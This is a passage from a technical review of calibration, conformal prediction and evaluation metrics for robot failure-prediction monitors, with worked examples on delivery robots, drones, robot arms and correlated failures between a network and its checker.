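A predictor trained on corrupted images may rank real images well and still give failure probabilities that are far too high. This matters if the robot compares the score with a limit from a decision rule, such as stopping whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%. For that, the score $s(x)$ must be *calibrated*:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid s(x)=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p.$$

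If the scores are calibrated, 5% of the images that score 5% should be failures. Discrimination is a separate property, as two scores for the same 1,000 images show. The delivery robot's network fails on 50 of these images.

| | Score on the 50 failures | Score on the 950 successes | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 5% | 5% | yes | 0.5 |
| Perfect ranking | 60% | 40% | no | 1.0 |

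The constant score is calibrated but useless, because it can't separate failures from successes. The other score ranks every failure above every success, but its probabilities are all wrong. With a 1% limit, the robot would stop on every image under either score. Remapping can't help the constant score because every image has the same value, but engineers can correct the other score by mapping 60% to 100% and 40% to 0%.

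### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To check calibration, engineers sort test images into bins by score and plot the share of failures in each bin against the bin's average score. In this *reliability diagram*, a calibrated score follows the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m-\bar p_m\big|,$$

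where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ images, $f_m$ is its share of failures and $\bar p_m$ is its average score. The constant score above has an ECE of 0 and the perfect ranking has one of 40%.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 equal bins, each about 7 percentage points wide, which is too coarse for rare failures. Suppose 500 images score 1% but fail 5% of the time, and another 500 score 5% but fail 1% of the time. The ranking is backwards, but all the images fall into the lowest bin, where the average score and the failure rate are both 3%, so the ECE is 0. With bins 2 points wide, it is 4%. Very narrow bins hold few images and can show a gap even when the scores are correct. If a bin holds ten images with a correct score of 5%, its failure rate can be 0% or 10% but not 5%, so the gap is at least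 5 points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore also reports several versions of ECE, along with the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which need no bins.

### Correcting scores on held-out data

*Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw outputs by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out images. For a failure probability $p$, this means

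$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $T=2$, a score of 0.1% becomes 3.1%. The order of the images doesn't change, and a score of 50% stays at 50%. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a predictor that was trained with extra weight on failures and so outputs 50% when the true probability is 5%. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the right-hand side, and a constant of $-\ln 19$ changes this 50% to 5%.

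*Isotonic regression* fits a step function from score to failure probability that never decreases. If three equally large groups of images, in order of score, fail 2%, 6% and 4% of the time, it gives the first group 2% and merges the other two at 5%. It can correct more complicated errors than temperature scaling, but each step must contain enough failures to estimate its height. On a 110-layer network that classifies photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that isotonic regression cut the ECE from 16.5% to 5.0%, while temperature scaling cut it to 1.3%. Both methods assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as later ones.

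Predicted standard deviations can be corrected in a similar way. Suppose engineers divide the error on each of nine held-out images by the standard deviation that the variance head predicted, and get these ratios:

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 3.5

The factor that minimises the Gaussian loss is the root mean square of the ratios, here 1.53. It raises a predicted standard deviation of 0.4 m to 0.61 m, and the Gaussian probability of an error above 1 m from 1.2% to about 10%. The 10% still assumes that the errors are Gaussian, and nine ratios are too few to confirm that.

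### A conformal interval from nine images

*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about the shape. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version, which works as follows for a distance $\hat d$ with a predicted standard deviation $\hat\sigma$:

1. Choose a score that is large when the prediction is bad, such as the ratio $|d-\hat d|/\hat\sigma$.
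2. Compute it on $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, rounding up.
4. For each new image, output the interval $\hat d\pm\hat q\,\hat\sigma$.

For 80% intervals, $\hat q$ is the eighth smallest of the nine ratios, 2.0. If the network outputs 3.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the interval runs from 2.6 to 4.2 m.

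The proof is a counting argument. If the new image and the other nine are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, then the new image's ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is no larger than $\hat q$. Independent images from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, although bad standard deviations give intervals too wide to be useful.

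Small calibration sets limit what the method can guarantee. Nine images are too few for a 95% interval, which would require the tenth smallest ratio, and a 99% interval requires at least 99 images. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine images and a target of 80%, about one set in five gives a true coverage below 70%. With 1,000 images and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

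### Coverage in each kind of scene

The coverage is also an average over scenes. If 90% of the robot's images show daylight and 10% show night, intervals that always contain the true distance by day and never by night have 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups such as day scenes, night scenes or thin chains, but they must choose the groups in advance and collect enough labeled images of each.

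The guarantee also does not hold for the subset of images on which the robot acts. Suppose the robot stops for the 20% of images with the widest intervals, and all of those intervals contain the true distance. If overall coverage is 90%, the intervals on the remaining images miss the true distance 12.5% of the time. Checking coverage at each interval width would reveal this.

Some methods adjust the intervals to the scene. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses a robot's camera images to adjust the intervals for predictions of the robot's motion. Without the images, the method couldn't distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones, and the robot moved too cautiously through the familiar ones.

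### Frames from one continuous drive

A camera can collect 1,000 frames in under two minutes, but they are not 1,000 exchangeable examples. They share the weather, the street and any smudge on the lens. Suppose the score has a Gaussian distribution, with part of its variance coming from differences between drives and the rest from differences between frames. Engineers set a 90% limit using an unlimited number of frames from a single drive:

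| Share of variance between drives | Average coverage on a new drive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 62% |

More frames from the same drive would not help, and a test on other frames from that drive would show 90% in every row.

One remedy is to treat each drive as one example and keep only its highest score. A 90% limit then needs at least nine drives, and a 99% limit needs at least 99. The calibration drives must still be exchangeable with later ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets alarm thresholds from the highest score in each run, warns that worn hardware and sensor drift break this assumption.

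### Alarm thresholds from successful runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses runs in this way to set the alarm thresholds of a system called FIPER. FIPER watches robots that learned a task from demonstrations and predicts task failure, whether or not perception is the cause. Its first score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the robot's network, and its second measures how widely the network's possible next actions are spread. FIPER sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

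In the simplest version, engineers record $M$ successful runs, find the highest score in each run, and set each threshold at the $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a $\delta$ chance of causing a false alarm. The method gives no similar bound on missed failures because the calibration set contains no failed runs.

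The researchers tried three kinds of threshold, each at ten values of $\delta$ from 1% to 10%, and averaged the results:

| Threshold | False-alarm proof applies | Failures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% |
| Band that varies over the run | yes | 72% | 16% |
| Separate limit at each time step | no | 91% | 35% |

Even the first two thresholds exceeded their limits, which averaged 5.5%. Many test runs had altered objects or starting positions, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also requires separate runs for training the unfamiliarity score and for calibration, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both. Their main results use the third threshold. They had ten successful runs for each of the two real-world tasks, too few to support a limit below 1/11 (about 9%). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for small calibration sets,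 so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

Changed conditions remain the main difficulty. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies its threshold unchanged to altered tasks, but its guarantee covers only successful runs on the original tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered runs to the training or calibration data, which improved detection after such changes but did not restore the formal guarantee.

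A method can also limit missed failures if its calibration set includes failed runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests many thresholds for predicting robot-arm failures. It keeps those that meet, with 90% confidence, both a false-alarm limit and a target for failures caught in time. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, which happened in four to seven of 14 experiments, depending on the limit and target chosen. In the remaining experiments, the thresholds always met both requirements on familiar tasks. On new tasks, they met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of cases.

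A conformal threshold based on each run's highest score met the false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. The results on familiar tasks are consistent with the threshold's guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate can exceed the limit for many individual sets. The comparison also favours the new method because it leaves out the experiments in which that method declined.

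### PAC-Bayes bounds on missed failures and false alarms

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, had already trained failure predictors with limits on both kinds of error. Their method uses *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds the error on new cases by the training error plus a penalty. Instead of one predictor, training produces a probability distribution $Q$ over network weights. Before seeing the $N$ training environments, the engineers fix another distribution, $Q_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments,

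$$\text{expected error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler term grows as training moves $Q$ away from $Q_0$. In the drone experiment, the researchers therefore trained $Q_0$ on 10,000 separate environments, which let $Q$ stay close to it. With $N=10{,}000$ and 99% confidence, the penalty is at least 2.2 percentage points. Each environment, such as a new arrangement of obstacles, counts as one example however many images the robot takes there, so the proof holds even if images from the same environment are correlated.

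The error here is the share of runs with either a missed failure or a false alarm. If failures are rare, a predictor can keep that share low by never raising an alarm. Farid and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, on a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Putting all the weight on one rate gives a bound on that rate alone. The penalty then grows as failures become rarer. With the same $N$ and confidence, their formula gives a bound on the miss rate that is at least 16 percentage points above the training value if a quarter of runs fail, and at least 61 points above it if 5% fail. They acknowledge that a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time might need a very large number of training environments.

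They tested the method on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images and on an arm that grasps mugs. In the "hidden obstacles" case, some obstacles are behind others, out of the drone's sight. The arm used three control networks of differing skill.

| Task | Runs that fail | Bound on predictor error | Error in simulation | Error on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
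| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, most skilled | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, medium | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, least skilled | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In simulation, the bounds were only 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points above the measured errors. But for the most skilled arm, a predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong on 12.4% of runs, not far above the bound of 8.7%. The separate bounds on the drone's miss rate and false-alarm rate were also close to the simulated rates.

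The hardware results are weaker evidence. On the medium arm, the error was 13.3%, slightly above the bound, but with only 30 trials the excess could be due to chance. The predictor caught all of the drone's failures, but there were only 11. The proof also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training environments, and simulated environments and real rooms come from different distributions.

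### Calibration when conditions change

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, let the temperature depend on the image. Their predictor estimates whether a small camera-driven car will still be safely on its track up to 50 frames later. A second network compresses and reconstructs each image, and its reconstruction error gives an anomaly score $a(x)$ between 0 and 1. The temperature is then roughly

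$$T(x)=T_0\,e^{w\,a(x)},$$

so unusual images move the probability towards 50%. The full method also uses a second anomaly score, based partly on the steering, and averages the predictions for the original image and eight slightly altered copies.

The researchers fitted the weights on normal drives and artificial changes such as fog and compression. They then tested the car in darkness, with blur, with disturbed steering and throttle, and with processing delays. The mean ECE over these conditions was:

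| Method | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 23.3% |
| Fixed temperature | 21.8% |
| Best earlier method | 18.4% |
| Averaging over altered copies only | 16.2% |
| Full method | 11.6% |

This method has no formal guarantee. It assumes that two images with the same original probability and anomaly scores are about equally likely to be safe, whatever made them unusual. Mao and colleagues don't test this assumption directly, but point to the improvement in all four conditions as indirect support.

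Better calibration also doesn't recover most of the lost discrimination. In darkness, the original predictor's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.68, and a higher temperature mainly moves the probabilities towards 50%. That suited this car, which was safe in about half of the normal frames. For a delivery robot that fails on 5% of images, the same correction could make the predicted failure probabilities much too high. The correction would also barely change an overconfident prediction on any image that doesn't look unusual.

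## Measuring failure prediction for a robot that must act

An engineer choosing a monitor needs to know how many failures it would miss and how often it would interrupt the robot, but most studies report other measures. The table gives the question behind each common measure and whether its value changes if failures become rarer while the monitor ranks them as well as before.

| Measure | Question | Depends on how common failures are |
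|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a random failure score higher than a random success? | no |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | What share of alarms is correct, averaged over all levels of recall? | yes |
| False-alarm rate at 95% recall | What share of correct outputs does the monitor flag when it catches 95% of failures? | no |
| Risk-coverage curve | What share of the accepted outputs is wrong, for each share the robot accepts? | yes |

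AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while the false-alarm rate at 95% recall measures it at only one, so one can improve while the other doesn't. When Yatbaz and colleagues used four scans instead of one with TRIM's larger feature set, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.692, but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed at 83%.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that the precision-recall area can rise because the monitor got better or because the primary network got worse. When the best version of TRIM catches half of the failures, about 27% of its alarms are correct. If failures made up 1% of scans instead of 15%, only 2% of its alarms would be correct with the same ranking.

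### Risk and coverage

Suppose a robot acts only on outputs without an alarm. *Coverage* is the share of outputs it accepts, and *selective risk* is the share of accepted outputs that are failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the delivery robot's monitor raises 135 alarms, so the robot accepts the outputs for the other 865 images, including 10 failures that the monitor missed. Coverage is 86.5% and selective risk is 10/865, or 1.2%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) uses a definition in which a graded loss can replace the count of failures, so that an error of 4 m counts for more than one of 1.2 m.

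*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. According to the paper, separate research communities pursued the same goal with different measures, rarely compared their methods and tested on few causes of failure. The paper compared their methods on ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat the classifier's highest class probability across the whole range of tests.

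Even that baseline was sensitive to rounding. For one accurate classifier, 32-bit arithmetic rounded many probabilities to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. The AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC gives too much weight to failures ranked among the safest images. Suppose a monitor ranks 1,000 images from safest to riskiest. A failure in first place goes undetected at every level of coverage, and one in 501st place goes undetected at half of them, so the first should count twice as much. AURC counts it about 11 times as much, because selective risk is 100% when the only accepted image is a failure.

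Their correction divides the undetected failures by all images instead of only the accepted ones. In the delivery robot's example, this *generalised risk* is 10/1,000, or 1%. Its average over all levels of coverage is the AUGRC, which for a primary network with accuracy $a$ is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

TRIM's AUROC of 0.704, with a detector that succeeds on 84.75% of scans, gives an AUGRC of 5.0%. A random score would give 7.6%, and a perfect ranking would give 1.2%.

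Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which of 13 methods were in the top three on five of six data sets. In one comparison, AURC gave a better score to the method with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking, because the other method had a few very confident failures. Those failures were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC can also amplify the effect of labelling mistakes.

### Monitors on different primary networks

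In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argue that AUROCs for failure prediction are not comparable between primary networks, because each network makes different mistakes and its monitor therefore has a different task. Suppose one network fails on 50 difficult images in 1,000, and a weaker network fails on the same 50 and on 150 blurred ones. With either network, the monitor ranks a difficult failure above a random success 70% of the time. It ranks a blurred failure above a random success 95% of the time. Its AUROC is therefore 0.70 with the first network and about 0.89 with the weaker one, even though it is no better at detecting the difficult failures.

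| | Stronger network | Weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| AUGRC | 1.6% | 3.8% |

The weaker network has the higher AUROC because most of its failures are easy to find, but it leaves more than twice as many failures undetected on average.

This problem affected the published comparison between ConfidNet, the trained confidence network, and Monte Carlo dropout. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* confirmed that ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than dropout on two sets of small photographs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had a lower, and therefore better, AURC on both sets (0.0670 compared with 0.0727 on the 100-class photographs).

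*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) goes further and warns that AUROC encourages researchers to make their networks less accurate. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) disputes this. Across 484 classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. Less accurate networks therefore do not generally get a higher AUROC, but a particular comparison can still mislead. For example, TRIM's 0.704 on laser scans and the 0.91 that Keser and Knoll report for camera images do not show which monitor is better.

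### TRIM's alarm budget

An alarm budget converts recall and false-alarm rate into shares of everything the robot sees. TRIM's detector fails on 15.25% of the test scans. To catch 95% of those failures, the monitor must also flag 75.9% of the correct scans, so the share of scans with an alarm is

$$0.1525\times0.95+0.8475\times0.759=0.79.$$

Undetected failures make up $0.1525\times0.05$, or 0.76%, of all scans. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The last row gives the range across all versions that Yatbaz and colleagues tested, and the other rows are for the best version.

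| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Scans with an alarm | Undetected failures (share of all scans) | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 28% | 7.6% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 55% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 79% | 0.76% | 18% |
| 99% | 92–95% | 93–95% | 0.15% | 16% |

The data set has two labelled scans per second. In a minute of driving, the 95% threshold would raise an alarm on about 95 of 120 scans and miss one failure. The 50% threshold would raise an alarm on 33 scans and miss nine failures. Both thresholds raise too many alarms for a car that brakes at every one.

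A better detector alone would not solve this problem. If it failed on only 1% of scans and the monitor ranked scans as well as it does now, the 95% threshold would still flag 76% of all scans, because nearly all the alarms come from correct outputs.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low miss rates. Suppose one monitor ranks 90% of failures above every success but scores the other 10% no better than chance. Another ranks 90% of successes below every failure but cannot tell the remaining successes from failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but to catch 99% of failures, the first must flag 90% of successes and the second only 9.9%. Measuring performance at such low miss rates also requires many failures. At 99% recall, a monitor misses only about nine of TRIM's 918 test failures.

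### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure a monitor by how it changes the robot's safety and its progress. Let $R^S$ be a score for the safety of what happens after an output, and $R^M$ a score for progress on the task. The primary network is $f$, the network with its monitor is $(f,m)$, and $f^*$ is a network that is always right. Averaged over inputs,

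$$\text{safety gain}=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)}-R^S_f\big],$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*}-R^S_{(f,m)}\big],$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f-R^M_{(f,m)}\big].$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. In the simplest version, every undetected failure counts as one unit of lost safety and every false alarm as one unit of lost progress. With a failure rate $h$, a miss rate $\mu$ and a false-alarm rate $\phi$, the safety gain is then $h(1-\mu)$, the residual hazard is $h\mu$ and the availability cost is $(1-h)\phi$. At its 95% threshold, TRIM has a safety gain of 0.145, a residual hazard of 0.008 and an availability cost of 0.643.

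Dario and colleagues used this version for their runway detector, which had a hazard of 0.202 without a monitor. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
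| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Network activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Position and activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Image and activations | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Only the activation monitor did much better than chance at finding failures. Adding the image-property monitor to the other two caught failures in another 2.3% of images but wrongly rejected another 10.8%, nearly five false alarms for each extra failure caught. The position monitor raises false alarms by design, because it rejects every image from outside the intended approach, even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

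### Consequences, episodes and warning time

The simple version treats each image separately, but a robot's alarms affect what happens next. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and most runs included disturbances such as smoke or sun flare. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detection box appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

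| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and correct images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when measured image by image. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80%, because a single alarm ended the run. If errors were independent, even a 0.5% false-alarm rate per image would interrupt two thirds of 220-image runs.

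A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. Rejecting a safe zone could leave it with a worse one, or force it to stop its motors and open a parachute where it was. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when judged by the zones it rejected, but 0.108 when judged by where the drone would land. The second gain was negative for some images.

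Failures also differ in their consequences. Suppose 45 of the delivery robot's 50 failures would cause a needless stop, counted as 1 unit of harm each, and five would cause a collision, counted as 100 each. A monitor that catches only the 45 minor failures has a miss rate of 10% but leaves 500 units of harm. One that catches the five serious failures and 25 minor ones has a miss rate of 40% but leaves only 20 units. The risk estimator in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, which weights failures by their consequences while the car is driving, had an F1 score twice that of the best baseline. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses safety gain because ordinary precision and recall count every misperception as equally hazardous.

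Counting errors by frame can also exaggerate or hide a problem. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores errors by the avoidance effort they cause. It describes a nonexistent object that stayed about 20 m ahead of a car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. A frame count gives 39 errors, but the planner has to handle only one event. A monitor that catches half of all failed frames might raise an alarm during every event, or it might miss half of the events completely.

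Event-based scores can include the time of the alarm. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robot tasks, uses a *time-weighted accuracy* that gives more credit for earlier alarms:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{detected}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right)+\frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right].$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in failed run $i$, $T_i$ is the length of the run, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful runs without an alarm. Dropping the time factor gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Neither score shows whether the robot had enough time to respond. An alarm halfway through a 20-second run gets half credit even if the collision follows 0.2 seconds later.

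*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested responses directly on simulated robot arms. The researchers saved the state of each run at regular intervals, then restarted from those points with different responses. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing had a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34.

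They also calculated when it pays to stop and start again. If a share $p$ of runs fail, the monitor catches a share $r$ of them, each caught failure saves $B$ and each false alarm costs $C$, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate has the form

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{rB}{C}.$$

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The limit is low partly because every failure in these experiments was a timeout, so stopping early saved little. With $p=5\%$ and $r=80\%$, the limit is 4.2% if $B$ equals $C$ and 42% if $B$ is ten times $C$, as it might be for a collision. The real monitors scored better on the usual detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed a benefit over never intervening.

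### Credit for elapsed time

Differences in run length can also inflate scores for whole runs. Researchers often end a run when the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue until a time limit. Failed runs are therefore longer, and a monitor can identify them from elapsed time alone. *EgoOddball* measured this effect with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. The audit set the clock's threshold by the same procedure as for FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues. The table gives the balanced accuracy on FIPER's five tasks. The last column includes only runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length, where the clock scores 0.5 by design.

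| Task | Clock | FIPER | FIPER, runs still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 1.000 | 0.969 | too few runs |

An engineer can calculate the most that any clock could earn before testing a monitor. If $F_S(t)$ and $F_F(t)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $t$, a clock that alarms after step $t$ leaves a share $F_S(t)$ of the successes alone and catches a share $1-F_F(t)$ of the failures. The highest possible balanced accuracy is therefore

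$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\max_t\big[F_S(t)-F_F(t)\big]\Big).$$

On Stacking, this ceiling is 0.99, but the clock scored 0.5 because its threshold came from a separate set of successful runs. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs. In a controlled test with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

Time-weighted accuracy penalizes the clock for alarming late. The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on that measure, though a clock with the best possible alarm time would have beaten FIPER on two of the five tasks. Comparing only runs still in progress at the same step removes the clock's advantage. *EgoOddball* also cites a similar check in *RESCUE*, where the AUROC of a monitor that counted steps since the arm last made progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637 once the test controlled for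 run length.

A robot can reasonably use elapsed time to predict failure, since a delivery that takes twice as long as usual may well have gone wrong, but a vision monitor should improve on that prediction. In a further test on 1,248 runs of a fixed length, *EgoOddball* compared a monitor that used camera images with one that used only the time, the robot's state and its actions. The images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 that the researchers had set in advance as a useful gain.

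## Whether the predictor fails on the same inputs as the primary network

A monitor is less useful if it misses a larger share of failures in the scenes where the primary network fails more often. For example, it may catch most failures overall but miss half of those in glare, where the network may fail most often.

### Two average rates and their covariance

For a robot's images of scene type $x$, let $h(x)$ be the share on which the primary network fails, and let $\mu(x)$ be the share of those failures that the monitor misses. The share of images in that scene type with an undetected failure is then $h(x)\mu(x)$. The overall chance of an undetected failure is $\mathbb{E}[h\mu]$, the average of this share across scene types, weighted by how common each type is.

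The covariance of $h$ and $\mu$ is the average product of their deviations from their own averages, $\bar h$ and $\bar\mu$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)(\mu-\bar\mu)\big]=\mathbb{E}[h\mu]-\bar h\,\bar\mu.$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{undetected failure})=\bar h\,\bar\mu+\mathrm{Cov}(h,\mu).$$

Here is an example for the delivery robot:

| Scene | Share of images | Network fails | Monitor misses | Undetected failures (share of all images) |
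|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.045% |
| Glare | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Overall | 100% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 1.05% |

If the two kinds of failure were independent, undetected failures would make up 2.9% × 9.5% = 0.28% of images. The actual figure is nearly four times that, and the difference of 0.77 percentage points is the covariance.

In 10,000 images there are 290 failures, 200 of them in glare. An engineer who counted the failures the monitor missed would find about 105, a miss rate of 36%. This rate already includes the effect of the covariance, so multiplying it by the 2.9% failure rate gives the correct 1.05%. The 9.5% comes from averaging the miss rates for each scene type, weighted by how common the scenes are. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, warn against this shortcut. Because the sign of the covariance is unknown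 in advance, the result of using it can't be relied on as an upper or lower limit.

The 36% miss rate holds only for this mix of scenes. If low winter sun raises the share of scenes with glare from 10% to 30%, the miss rate rises to 45% and undetected failures rise to 3.0% of images, even though neither the network nor the monitor has changed.

### Separately written programs that fail together

This argument comes from research on software reliability. Some engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that two programs that each failed once in 1,000 uses would fail together only once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development is not enough. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program for the task fails on input $x$. Two programs chosen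 independently both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs whose difficulty ranges from 0 to 0.7. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time.

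*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Popov and Strigini later applied the same reasoning to a program and its checker, which gives the formula for the robot. They note that many engineers doubt the benefits of duplicate programs but accept checkers as obviously good practice, perhaps because a checker is simpler and does a different job.

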